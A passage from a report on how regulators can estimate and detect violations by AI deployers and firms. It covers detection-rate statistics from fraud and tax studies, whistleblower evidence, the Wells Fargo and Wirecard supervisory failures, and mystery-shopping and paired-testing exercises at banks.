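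Suppose testers open 30 accounts and hold 20 conversations on each, and the correlation is 0.1. The divisor is 1 + (19 × 0.1) = 2.9, so the 600 tests provide as much information as about 207 independent ones. The chance of catching a failure that occurs in 0.5% of conversations drops from 95% to roughly 65%. More conversations on the same accounts would help only a little, because at this correlation 30 accounts cannot provide more information than 300 independent tests. To get the information of about 600 independent tests, the testers would need 87 accounts with 20 conversations each, or 600 accounts with one conversation each.

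Testers may also miss failures, especially if the chatbot gives wrong advice in a confident tone. If they notice only half, they need 1,197 independent tests instead of 598. The results apply only to the version they tested and the kind of questions they asked, so 600 questions about opening hours would show very little about the quality of pension advice.

### Estimating what examiners miss

Examiners miss violations in firms as well as in conversations. The estimate of 130 violators among the 1,000 deployers is right only if examiners caught every violator they visited. If they caught only half, the true number would be about 260. Random selection and weighting cannot reveal the violators that examiners missed, because these methods correct only for the firms nobody visited.

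The share of firms where examiners find a violation equals the share that violate multiplied by the detection rate. A finding of 13% could mean that 13% violate and examiners catch them all, or that 39% violate and examiners catch a third. To tell which is true, a regulator needs outside information about the detection rate.

#### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) draws its evidence from the Enron accounting scandal of late 2001. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms in the United States, had audited Enron, an energy company, and suspicion spread to all of Andersen's clients. They had to find new auditors, who were afraid of missing another Enron, while journalists and investors who bet on falling share prices looked for the next scandal. Companies with other auditors received less of this scrutiny.

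The study covers American listed companies with more than $750 million in assets, of which 353 were former Andersen clients and 2,404 were not. It counts misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The extra scrutiny could not have deterred this misconduct, because it was already under way when the scandal broke.

If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the scrutiny exposed all of it among former Andersen clients, then the normal detection rate is the rate of exposed fraud in the other companies divided by the rate among former Andersen clients. The reported figures for corrections to published accounts, leaving out clerical errors, are 117 of the 2,404 other companies (4.9%) and 51 of the 353 former clients (14.4%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives an estimated detection rate of 0.34.

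Dyck and colleagues repeated this for four measures of misconduct. The detection rate was 0.29 for fraud that auditors exposed, 0.34 for corrected accounts, 0.47 for securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits, and 0.52 for cases brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their preferred figure, which combines the two measures most closely tied to auditors' work, is 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.45. By this estimate, about two-thirds of corporate frauds go undetected.

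In an average year from 1998 to 2005, 3.4% of large listed companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that share by the detection rate of 0.33 gives an estimated total, including undetected fraud, of about 10%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 14%. The same calculation gives 41% for misstated accounts, but many of those misstatements may have been minor.

The result depends on both assumptions. To test the first, that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies, Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000. Andersen's clients did not look worse on any of them. Some of these measures count only exposed fraud, so they could miss a difference if Andersen had been unusually bad at exposing it, although earlier research had found Andersen about as rigorous as its rivals. The researchers also repeated the comparison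 for 2004 to 2006, when the special attention should have faded, and found no significant difference between the groups. If Andersen's clients had been more prone to fraud, a difference should have remained.

The second assumption, that scrutiny exposed every fraud among former Andersen clients, is almost certainly false. If the new auditors and journalists missed some frauds, the normal detection rate is lower than 0.33 and fraud is more common than 10%. Dyck and colleagues therefore call their 10% estimate a lower bound. But the estimate could also be too high, because nervous new auditors may have insisted on correcting accounts that a calmer auditor would have accepted.

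The 10% figure is less certain than its interval suggests. It uses a detection rate measured on auditors' discoveries and corrected accounts to estimate securities fraud in general. With the rate measured on securities fraud, 0.47, the estimate would be about 7%. The rate of 0.29 for fraud exposed by auditors comes from only 21 cases, and it doubles to 0.59 when the researchers leave out communications and transport companies. "Fraud" here means an allegation that passed several filters and ended in a settlement, since these cases hardly ever reach a verdict on intent. Most of the study period falls before the post-Enron accounting law took full effect. There is good evidence that detection was far from complete, because all four measures point the same way and a separate test on smaller companies produced rates from 0.29 to 0.64, but this doesn't justify applying the one-third figure to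 AI violations.

#### Feinstein's model

Another method, named after Feinstein's (1990) paper *Detection Controlled Estimation*, uses the fact that some inspectors are better than others at finding violations. Regulators can use it without waiting for an auditor to collapse. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989) applied it to more than 1,000 inspections of American nuclear reactors to estimate how often plants broke safety rules. The estimates allowed for violations that inspectors missed and for violations that lasted from one inspection to the next.

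Suppose a regulator assigns deployers to two examiners at random. The first finds violations at 12% of the firms assigned to them, and the second at 6%. With enough firms, chance cannot explain the gap, so the second examiner must catch about half as many violators as the first. But the results don't show how many violators there are. The true share is 12% if the first examiner catches all of them, and 20% if the first catches only 60%.

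Feinstein's approach estimates violation and detection together. In its simplest form,

chance of a recorded violation = F(firm's traits) × G(examiner's traits).

F is the probability that the firm violates, and might depend on its size, sector and type of AI. G is the probability that the examiner notices a violation, and might depend on the examiner's identity, experience and time on site. A computer searches for the versions of F and G that make the actual pattern of findings most likely.

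Separating F from G requires two things. First, some traits must affect detection without affecting violation. The examiner's identity is a good candidate, since a lender cannot have broken a rule last year because of who visits this year. It no longer qualifies if managers send their best examiners to the most suspicious firms, because the model would then attribute to an examiner's skill what is due to a worse set of firms. Second, the model must assume a mathematical form for F and G, because differences between examiners don't determine the overall level.

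In *The Individual Income Reporting Gap*, Erard and Feinstein adapted the method to tax. Their model has one equation for whether a taxpayer understates an item of income, another for the understated amount N, and a third for the share D that the examiner detects. The examiner's correction A equals N × D. A is zero if the taxpayer understated nothing or the examiner missed everything, and positive if the examiner found all or part of the understated amount. In each case, the model adds the probabilities of the two possibilities. It assumes that N follows a lognormal distribution, in which most amounts are modest and a few are very large.

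A simulation illustrates the method with three examiners who detect 30%, 50% and 80% of hidden income on average. Scaling up the two weaker examiners' findings to match the best examiner's gets much closer to the true total but still falls short, because even the best examiner misses a fifth of hidden income on average. The estimate of the remainder depends on the assumed lognormal distribution.

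Erard and Feinstein studied real returns from tax year 2001 and found that examiners' detection rates ranged from single digits to nearly 100%. For people who had filed the form for their own non-farm business, every $100 of hidden income that examiners found implied $292 of hidden income in total. For people who hadn't filed the form, it implied $1,640, mainly because examiners often didn't look for business income that nobody had declared. Examiners could similarly miss AI systems that aren't in a deployer's own inventory, since an examiner who works through the inventory has no reason to look for them.

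#### How far to trust the correction

The model's correction can make up nearly half of the published estimate. GAO reports that the correction raised the estimate of tax lost through individuals' underreporting in 2014 to 2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion a year.

IRS officials told GAO that they did not know whether the result was too high or too low. The model leaves out any kind of evasion that no examiner can spot. In a pilot with very wealthy taxpayers, a specialist team reviewed the same returns as the IRS's usual examiners and generally picked out different issues. If an examiner wrongly accuses taxpayers, the model may count those errors as skill and scale up the other examiners' results to match. The method also needs each examiner to have checked about 15 returns with the same type of income, which is harder with a sample of 4,000. Officials said they could not test the model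 in the field because the IRS cannot audit the same taxpayer twice. Managers of the examiners who did the audits had not heard of the method, so nobody was using its results to improve the examiners' training.

A regulator that publishes such an estimate should give a range. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026), for example, puts the yearly federal loss from tax fraud at $116 billion to $304 billion.

### Choosing and checking AI deployers

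These methods suit AI deployers, and in one respect AI is easier to study than tax. If a deployer has kept a copy of its model, two teams can test the same version without knowing each other's results. Suppose one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 faults appear on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, which suggests that it detects about two-thirds of all faults. If so, its 20 faults are two-thirds of a total of about 30, and the two teams together have found 25 of them. If some faults are hard for both teams to find, the true total will be higher.

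A regulator can also run its own version of the Andersen experiment. It might choose 40 of 200 deployers at random for a very thorough examination and give the other 160 the usual one. If examiners find violations at 12 of the 40 (30%) but only 16 of the 160 (10%), the usual examination catches about a third of the violators that the thorough one would. With random assignment, the regulator wouldn't have to assume that the groups were alike to begin with. The estimate would still be rough, because the smaller group has only 12 known violators. The thorough examinations will also miss some violations, so the usual examination's real detection rate is probably below a third.

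The firms that ASIC reviewed in Australia averaged 27 AI uses each, so examiners will often have time to check only a few systems per firm. If a firm had a one-in-ten chance of a visit and each of its systems then had a one-in-five chance of a check, each system checked represents 50 systems. Shared suppliers also reduce what a sample can show. If 30 lenders use the same scoring model, a fault in that model may appear at all of them. The regulator should record the supplier and version at every visit, and count those lenders as far fewer than 30 independent pieces of evidence.

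The main drawback of random visits is that examiners miss violators they would have caught elsewhere. If the regulator in the first example had known of another 90 firms as risky as its flagged 100, visiting those instead of 90 random firms would have found about 36 violators rather than 9. Making only 40 random visits a year would reduce this loss, but the estimate for the unflagged firms would then have a margin of error of about plus or minus nine percentage points. Combining three years of visits would narrow that to about five points. The IRS began combining three years of audits in 2006 for the same reason, but tax returns change slowly, whereas a three-year average for AI would include systems that firms have since replaced. Most regulators would do better to make about 90 random visits in one year, use the results to correct the risk scores, and repeat the exercise when the technology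 in the market has clearly changed. A few random visits in the years between would still be useful, because they would keep giving the scoring model evidence from firms that were not selected by their risk scores.

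## Complaints, insiders and journalists

A regulator can visit only a small share of firms each year. Customers and employees deal with the others every day, and some of them will report what they see, either to the regulator or to a journalist. These reports take little effort to receive and can describe practices that no covert tester could observe. But some are mistaken or malicious, so officials must check them before relying on them.

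### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied how frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, kept those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed cases that courts dismissed, that settled for less than $3 million or that looked weak for other reasons. That left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron's, and none of the lawsuits over them reached a verdict.

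For each case, the three researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who had set off the exposure. A research assistant and at least one of the researchers coded each case separately, and the researchers coded every case again a year later without looking at the earlier results. Their conclusions sometimes differ from the popular account. Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee, became famous as the company's whistleblower, but the researchers credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with starting the chain of events. As a check, they looked at share prices, which fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the exposure they had identified.

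In 152 of the 216 cases, the exposure came from someone other than the company's own management or board. The shares differ slightly between versions of the study:

| Who exposed the fraud | October 2009 manuscript | 2007 working paper |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | 19% |
| Media | 13% | 14% |
| Industry regulators | 13% | 16% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 14% |
| SEC | 7% | 6% |

The later figures, from Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), also include the 14.5% of cases exposed by short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) likewise concluded that no single group exposes most frauds. Employees and industry regulators, such as those for medicines or energy, often come across fraud while doing other work, whereas SEC staff have to look for it.

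Weighting the cases in the 2009 manuscript by the fines and settlements that followed raises the media's share to 24%. Journalists gain most from exposing a big company, so a regulator cannot expect a national newspaper to investigate a small lender's scoring model.

The study covers only frauds that came to light, so it cannot show how many each group missed. Employees exposed about 26 of the 216 cases, or 12%. If only a third of frauds are ever detected, as the study of Arthur Andersen's former clients suggested, employees expose roughly 4% of all frauds. The figure could be somewhat higher, because some journalists may have had a secret source inside the company.

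### Whether rewards work

Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Health-care companies bill the government heavily, so their employees have a better chance of a reward than most. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the health-care frauds in their sample but only 14% of those in other industries, and the difference remained after they controlled for other features of the industries. This is good evidence that money encourages people to come forward, although the study was not an experiment. Successful claimants in the sample collected an average of $46.7 million each.

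Employees who speak up without a reward usually suffer for it. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the employee stayed anonymous. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. The accounting law that Congress passed after Enron gave whistleblowers some protection, but the researchers found no sign that it led more employees to come forward. Their data ended only about two years after the law passed, so they could have missed a slow effect.

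Dyck, Morse and Zingales proposed extending rewards to corporate fraud generally, and Congress did so for securities violations in 2010. The SEC now pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases where penalties exceed $1 million. It awarded more than $255 million to 47 people in the year to September 2024 (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024) and more than $60 million to 48 people the following year (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026).

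The SEC rejected all 24 whistleblower award claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* (Whistleblower Network News). *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) reported that by August the year's total was running slightly ahead of 2025, but the average award was the lowest on record. These figures are a poor measure of the quality of recent tips, because a tip earns an award only after an investigation has ended in penalties, and a few large cases can dominate a year.

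Rewards that depend on penalties also work only if the penalties are large. A year of maximum fines for one violation of New York City's hiring law would fall well short of the SEC's $1 million threshold. A programme with the SEC's rules would therefore pay nothing to a recruiter who revealed that an employer had hidden its hiring tool for a year.

### How a tip becomes evidence

Suppose an employee of the lender tells the regulator that colleagues approve the scoring model's refusals in about three seconds each, without opening the file. The regulator needs evidence that would be convincing without the employee's word.

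At intake, an official records the tip, gives it a reference number and asks for details that someone can check, such as dates, the name of the software and the team involved. If another agency is responsible, the official passes the tip on. Most of the test calls about New York's hiring law failed at this stage. The number of tips is also a problem. The SEC received about 27,000 in fiscal 2025, but about 12,000 of them came from two people.

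Officials then rank the tips. The employee's tip should rank high because the source saw the practice directly, the harm is continuing and the lender may soon delete the logs. The SEC considers similar factors when it sets awards, including how significant the information is, whether investors are still losing money, and whether the source can identify witnesses and documents or explain complicated transactions.

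A regulator can expose a source without naming them. If only four people review refusals and the regulator asks about three-second approvals, the lender will have a short list of suspects. The regulator can instead ask for a year of review logs from every team, or make the same request to several lenders, so that the question looks routine.

The regulator then checks the tip against the logs. If they show that employees spent a median of three seconds on each refusal, the regulator can prove this without the employee's testimony. If the median is four minutes, the employee may have been wrong, or may have seen one unusual team. Finally, a named official follows the case to a recorded outcome and compares the tip with others about the same firm or supplier, because three vague complaints about one scoring model can be stronger evidence than a detailed complaint that nobody can confirm.

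### Wells Fargo and the complaints nobody tested

Fortune (2017) reported that thousands of employees at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, opened as many as 2 million accounts without customers' consent. It had pressed its staff to sell each household eight products. The bank's national supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had evidence of the problem for years.

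*Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2020), an audit by the US Treasury's inspector general, reports that in December 2009 an OCC examiner read a report from the bank's ethics hotline listing 521 complaints about suspected sales violations in the first nine months of that year. In January 2010 examiners asked Carrie Tolstedt, the executive in charge, about some 700 whistleblower complaints that employees were cheating to meet sales targets. Tolstedt replied that the number was high because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which the bank then investigated.

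The OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) found no evidence that examiners had looked for the cause of 700 complaints or required the bank to analyse it. Examiners could have drawn 30 of the complaints at random, pulled the account records and phoned the customers. Even if only one complaint in ten was true, they would have had about a 96% chance of picking at least one true complaint.

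Examiners planned several times to check but never did. A 66-day review of staff pay planned for 2011 shrank to a 20-day look at the bank's own audits, with no sampling. In 2013 they planned to test complaints but postponed this until 2015, citing the bank's complexity and their own limited staffing. In October and December 2013 the Los Angeles Times reported that employees had forged signatures and opened accounts without customers' knowledge. In January 2014 the OCC nevertheless wrote to the bank that it had found no features of the pay scheme that would encourage aggressive selling, and also stated, "We did not perform transaction testing of allegations."

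The OCC received whistleblower complaints much better than it followed them up. Its review found that the unit receiving complaints had sound procedures and passed whistleblower cases on. But of the 14 cases about sales practices that the unit sent to the bank supervisors between March 2012 and September 2016, eight had no documents on file. The OCC kept its whistleblower records in three systems, none of which tracked a case from start to finish.

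Examiners told Treasury OIG that Wells Fargo's good reputation had given them confidence in its explanations. Some managers also misled them. The bank later admitted that managers had played down the sales pressure and the size of the problem during examinations in 2015. The OCC fined the bank $35 million in 2016, and the bank paid another $150 million to other authorities. By June 2018 the OCC had made one office responsible for recording and tracking whistleblower cases and had required examiners to analyse complaints at least once a year.

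The bank's hotline logged 521 complaints in nine months, while the OCC's supervisors received 14 whistleblower cases in four and a half years. Regulators of AI deployers should therefore ask for firms' internal complaint records as well as using the complaints they receive themselves. They should test a random sample of those records instead of asking managers what the numbers mean.

### Wirecard and the critics who became suspects

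Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the country's main share index in 2018. In June 2020 it announced that €1.9 billion in its accounts was missing, and it filed for insolvency three days later. Journalists, short sellers and whistleblowers had questioned its accounts for about five years.

German authorities often investigated Wirecard's critics. In February 2016 short sellers published a report accusing the company of wrongdoing, and its shares fell 22% in a day. Fraser Perring, who co-wrote the report, sent the findings to BaFin, the German financial regulator, but heard nothing until 2018, when he learned that he was under criminal investigation, according to Focus Malaysia's *Germany's long, lonely campaign*. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

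In January 2019 the Financial Times reported that a Wirecard executive in Singapore was suspected of using forged contracts. *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), by the EU's securities markets authority, ESMA, describes how Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, responded. Two days after the article, BaFin opened an investigation into possible market manipulation by people betting against Wirecard. On February 18 it banned new bets against the shares for two months. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that Germany's central bank had said financial stability did not require a ban. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against several people, including two Financial Times journalists. AP (2020) reported that prosecutors closed the case against the journalists in September 2020, after finding that their reporting was "fundamentally accurate" and that there was no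 evidence they had passed on inside information.

BaFin had reason to consider manipulation, because short sellers can profit by spreading false stories. It also asked FREP, the private panel that examined company accounts in Germany, to look at Wirecard's. But the short-selling ban affected that examination, because FREP took it as a sign that BaFin had good reason to think the allegations were false. BaFin later called this interpretation a misunderstanding.

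Secrecy rules and poor communication also kept evidence from the people who needed it. In early 2019 an anonymous whistleblower sent BaFin a law firm's preliminary report on the suspected forgery. BaFin could not give it to FREP without the sender's consent, and FREP received it months later from Wirecard itself. In March the Financial Times questioned whether much of the revenue from Wirecard's partner companies was real. A whistleblower sent BaFin a link to the article within days, but BaFin's accounting team did not learn of it until October.

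A regulator could have copied the newspaper's checks. Reporters visited the partners' offices in Dubai and the Philippines and found they were tiny or did not exist. They also checked 34 customers that internal documents listed under one partner. Fifteen said they had never heard of the partner, and eight had closed before the supposed business took place.

ESMA's reviewers acknowledged that hindsight could make the warning signs look clearer than they were. A verdict in the criminal trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two co-defendants is not due until January 14, 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026). But BaFin did not need hindsight to test the allegations separately from its inquiry into who was profiting from them. A short seller's motive doesn't make a claim false, though it is a reason to check the claim carefully.

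### Protection for people who report on AI

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI workers. Congress was still considering proposals in August 2026, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which calls for broader proposals. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that wider efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in September.

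Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but some dangers of advanced AI involve no lawbreaking. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in company shares by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but Sayidali and colleagues argue that the law offered little help. This gap in protection matters less for staff at most deployers, because a lender that discriminates or misleads customers, for example, is usually breaking existing law.

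California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish employees for reporting catastrophic risks or breaches of the law, but the protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks. A bank clerk or recruiter in California has to rely on the state's general labour law, which protects employees who report suspected violations to the authorities.

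The EU protects more of the people who see AI in use. Since August 2026, its Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. If an employer punishes someone after a report, the employer must prove it acted for another reason. Authorities must normally tell the whistleblower within three months what they have done about the report.

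### What complaints reveal about AI

People complain mostly about harm they can see, so ranking problems by the number of complaints can put them in the wrong order. Suppose a lender's scoring model wrongly refuses 500 applicants and its chatbot insults 50 customers. If 1% of those applicants and half of those customers complain, the regulator receives five complaints about the model and 25 about the chatbot. The chatbot then looks five times as harmful as the model, although the model harmed ten times as many people.

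| Harm | Would the person affected notice? | Who or what is more likely to reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot is abusive or contradicts itself | Yes | Customers' complaints |
| A fraud filter locks a customer out of an account | Yes, but perhaps not the cause | Customers' complaints, then logs |
| A chatbot gives wrong advice in a confident tone | Often only after losing money | Expert testers |
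| A model wrongly refuses a loan | Rarely | Tests and decision records |
| A hiring tool ranks one group lower | Almost never from one refusal | Comparisons across many applicants |
| Employees approve every AI decision unread | No | Employees and logs |

Complaint totals are also a poor guide to trends. If a new law required lenders to tell applicants that a model had refused them, complaints might triple in a month while the model stayed the same. A fall could mean that the lender had fixed the problem or that it had made its complaints page harder to find.

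Employees and contractors are a better source on internal use, and may know which tools are missing from the firm's inventory. But an employee at a lender who sees only the screen may not know whether a score is biased, and an engineer at the supplier may not know how the lender uses it. A regulator should invite tips from both and combine them.

Refusal letters should state whether software scored or ranked the person, and give a reference number for the logged decision. Complaint forms should ask for that number, or for the date and time, so that officials can find the version of the software that was used. Without these details, an investigator may be unable to reproduce what the person saw.

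People could also use AI to flood the regulator with complaints, since anyone can now generate thousands of plausible ones at almost no cost. At ten minutes each, reading 12,000 complaints would take 2,000 hours, or more than a year of one official's time. Honest customers also use AI to explain their problems, so officials should not reject complaints just because they look AI-written. They should instead group near-identical complaints, limit how many one person can file without a human check, and give priority to those with a reference number or document they can verify. Software can do much of the sorting, but officials should also read a random sample of the complaints it ranks lowest to check whether any are genuine.

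## Testing without the firm's knowledge

When a customer complains, the customer and the employee often remember the conversation differently. Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), gave this as a reason for sending undercover customers to financial advisers. According to Asia Advisers Network's *MAS to conduct "Mystery shopping" on financial advisers soon* (2017), an MAS director said that officials often could not tell from a complaint who was right, whereas a mystery shopper could report what the adviser had said. A regulator has the same problem when a customer complains about a chatbot's advice and the firm kept no log of the conversation.

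### Investment advice at British banks

In 2012 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, carried out 231 mystery shops at six large banks and building societies to find out how they advised people who had savings to invest. The FCA's *Assessing the quality of investment advice in the retail banking sector* (2013) describes the method in detail.

A market research company recruited volunteers from its panel as shoppers without telling them that the regulator was the client. It excluded people with more than £150,000 in assets, because a bank might have sent them to its service for wealthy customers. It also excluded people with more than £15,000 of unsecured debt, because an adviser might have just told them to repay it. It made sure that some shoppers were willing to take investment risk, because banks would have sent those who weren't to staff who could discuss only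 savings accounts.

Each shopper asked for advice on investing £30,000 to £40,000. In 90% of the shops they wanted to invest for at least five years, and in the rest for three to four years. Shoppers had no script and answered the adviser's questions from their own lives. They recorded every meeting, kept the documents they received, and went as far through the sale as they could without completing it. No shopper visited the same firm twice or did more than two shops, so no single shopper could have much effect on the results. FSA staff then judged the advice from the recordings and documents.

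The advice was unsuitable in 11% of the mystery shops. In another 15%, the adviser collected too little information for either the adviser or the FSA to tell whether the advice was suitable. Both failings broke the FSA's rules. One adviser learned that a customer owed about £9,000 on credit cards and was making only the minimum payments, but still recommended an investment.

The 11% figure depends heavily on what the shoppers asked for. Most of the shops with the three-to-four-year request ended in unsuitable advice, often because the adviser recommended a longer investment. There were only about 23 of these shops, but they must account for at least 12 of the roughly 25 cases of unsuitable advice, so the rate in the other 208 or so was about 6% at most. If the FSA had used both requests equally often, the overall figure would have been around 30% or higher. The FSA had a reason to limit the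 shorter request, because a good adviser would seldom respond to it by recommending an investment that the FSA could then assess. But a regulator that tests several scenarios should publish a separate result for each.

#### False details in the file

Some advisers entered false customer details to get round their firm's controls. One told a shopper with no experience of the stock market that a five-year term would probably make the system suggest a cautious investment. The adviser entered 20 years instead, and said the shopper could take the money out after three. The report the shopper received gave the 20-year term as if it were true.

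The FSA found that this did not lead to poor outcomes in the shops it assessed, and in some of them the controls had blocked suitable advice. But the file alone showed a customer with a 20-year plan and a recommendation that matched it. The FSA discovered the practice because it also had a recording of the meeting.

An employee at a lender that uses a scoring model could raise the income entered for an applicant until the model approves the loan. The log would accurately record the false income, so a regulator that relied on the log would conclude that the model and the employee had both followed the rules.

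The six firms agreed to retrain advisers, change their controls and review past sales, and the FSA required an independent third party to do or oversee the work. The FSA also opened an enforcement investigation into one firm. Angeloni (2021), in *Could ‘mystery shopping’ solve the advice sector’s problems?*, reports that, following the exercise, Santander UK paid a £12.4 million fine in 2014 for poor investment advice. The FCA has since sent mystery shoppers to mortgage advisers, car-finance sellers and banks that offer basic accounts.

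### Repeated exercises in Australia and Singapore

Australia's regulator, ASIC, calls its version "shadow shopping" because the shoppers are real customers. According to Money Management, financial planners had criticised ASIC's first exercise because its shoppers were not real customers. For the next exercise, in 2005, a research company phoned 19,000 households at random to find people who wanted advice on their pension savings or had recently received it. Each participant received $200, according to Fielding (2006) in *Conducting the shadow shop*.

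The company gathered 306 examples of advice, about one for every 62 households it phoned. ASIC's *Survey finds quality of advice on super still needs improvement* reports that 16% of the advice was unreasonable and another 3% probably was. Unreasonable advice was three to six times more common when the adviser had a conflict of interest, such as higher pay if the customer accepted the recommendation.

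In a later study of retirement advice, ASIC graded 64 examples against standards it had developed with a panel of 12 experts. It rated 3% as good, 58% as adequate and 39% as poor. According to InvestSMART, 86% of the customers rated their advice as good. A regulator that asks shoppers to score the advice themselves will miss much of what is wrong with it. In its two studies, ASIC looked at different kinds of advice and graded them differently, so the results don't show that advice got worse. With only 64 examples, the 39% figure also has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

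Singapore's results are easier to compare over time. Life Insurance International reports that 126 mystery shoppers made 500 visits to 11 banks and four insurers in 2011, and that a panel of industry practitioners reviewed the recommendations. The Monetary Authority of Singapore repeated the exercise between mid-2018 and the end of 2019 with 500 advisers at 12 insurers and advisory firms. The share of suitable recommendations rose from 70% to 88%, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Releases Results Of Third Mystery Shopping Exercise* (2021).

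With 500 shops in each exercise, the rise is too large to be chance, but better advice may not explain all of it. Most of the firms in the 2011 exercise were banks, while the later one covered insurers and advisory firms. MAS also announced the later mystery shopping in July 2017, about a year before it began. Some of the rise could therefore have come from firms expecting to be tested, and it might not last once the exercise ends.

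MAS also found more unsuitable recommendations and more improper use of gifts at roadshows than in sales from customer referrals. A regulator that tested only one channel could miss such a difference. Regulators testing a firm's AI should test the website, the app and the phone line separately, because the firm may run a different system on each.

The Singapore exercise was slow and labour-intensive. *MAS mystery shop gives advisors high marks* (Hamblin, 2021) reports that each shop took at least two meetings, so 500 shops meant at least 1,000 meetings. MAS published the results about 18 months after the last visits, and a firm could have replaced its chatbot several times in that period.

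### Paired tests at BancorpSouth

Ordinary mystery shopping can show that a firm gives bad advice, but a regulator needs paired tests to show whether the firm treats one group worse than another. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal agency, used paired tests in 2013 at BancorpSouth, a regional bank based in Mississippi. Inside Mortgage Finance's *CFPB’s First Use of ‘Mystery Shopping’ Results in $10.6M Fine* (2016) quotes the agency as saying that it had never before used testing to support an allegation of discrimination.

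According to the Justice Department's *Complaint*, the CFPB sent one Black tester and one white tester to the same branch within ten days of each other. Both posed as first-time homebuyers and asked the same loan officer what mortgage they could get. The CFPB assigned the Black tester a slightly higher credit score and income, less debt and more money for a down payment, so the bank could not blame worse treatment on a weaker financial position.

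At a branch in Madison, Alabama, the loan officer told the Black tester, whose credit score was 625, that lenders normally wanted 640, and steered her towards a more expensive loan. Nine days later the same officer told the white tester, whose score was 622, that the minimum was 620 and that she qualified for every type of loan the bank offered. The bank's own guidelines set the minimum at 620 for both conventional loans and the type the officer recommended to the Black tester. The officer also told the Black tester that she could afford a house costing $5,000 less than the white tester could, although her down payment was $3,500 larger.

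Some of the other differences are weaker evidence. In Tupelo, Mississippi, a loan officer gave the white tester the names of three estate agents and detailed advice on where to live, but told the Black tester only to find a good agent. That could be discrimination, or the officer could have been busier when the Black tester visited. The Madison evidence is much stronger because the investigators could compare what the officer there said with a written rule.

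The CFPB tested six branches in three states, and the complaint describes one pair of testers at each of four branches. If each pair were equally likely to favour either tester, all four would favour the white tester one time in 16. The tests alone would therefore have been weak evidence about the whole bank, but the government also had loan records and a recording of a staff meeting. The government estimated that, in the department where staff decided on loans individually, the bank had refused Black applicants for main mortgages 2.2 times as often as it would have if they had been white. In the recording, a manager told staff to turn down minority applicants within 21 days, a limit that did not apply to white applicants. In 2016 the Justice Department announced a settlement worth more than $10 million, so no court ruled on the allegations.

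The paired tests took place in the bank's Mortgage Department, where an automated system made nearly all the credit decisions. The differences arose before those decisions, when a customer asked a loan officer what was available. A regulator that had tested only the automated system would have missed them, because a customer who gives up after the first conversation never submits an application. Many firms now use chatbots for that conversation, so a regulator should test the chatbot as well as the model that makes the decision.

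#### How many pairs, and what counts as a difference

A regulator that wants to know how often a firm treats one group worse needs far more than four pairs. Suppose it sends 100 pairs of testers, each a man and a woman, to ask a lender for a loan, and records whether the lender offers each tester its cheaper product. Both testers receive the same answer in 72 pairs, only the man receives the cheaper offer in 20, and only the woman does in 8.

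The net difference is (20 − 8)/100, or 12 percentage points in favour of men, with a margin of error of about 10 points. To check whether chance could explain it, the regulator looks only at the 28 pairs that differed. If sex made no difference, each of those pairs would be like a coin toss, and 28 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 about 4% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the lender favours men, but the regulator would be wise to run more pairs before accusing the lender publicly.

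Before the tests begin, the regulator has to decide what counts as a difference. A conversation about a loan has dozens of features, such as its length, the documents the customer receives and the fees quoted. Anyone who searches all of them afterwards will find one that appears to favour men and another that appears to favour women.

### Instacart's price experiments

A test of Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, comes closest to a covert test of an AI deployer. In 2022 Instacart bought Eversight, whose AI software runs price experiments for retailers. Its website told retailers that "End shoppers are not aware that they’re in an experiment." In September 2025 the advocacy groups Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, together with Consumer Reports, a non-profit product tester, tested whether customers saw different prices for the same groceries.

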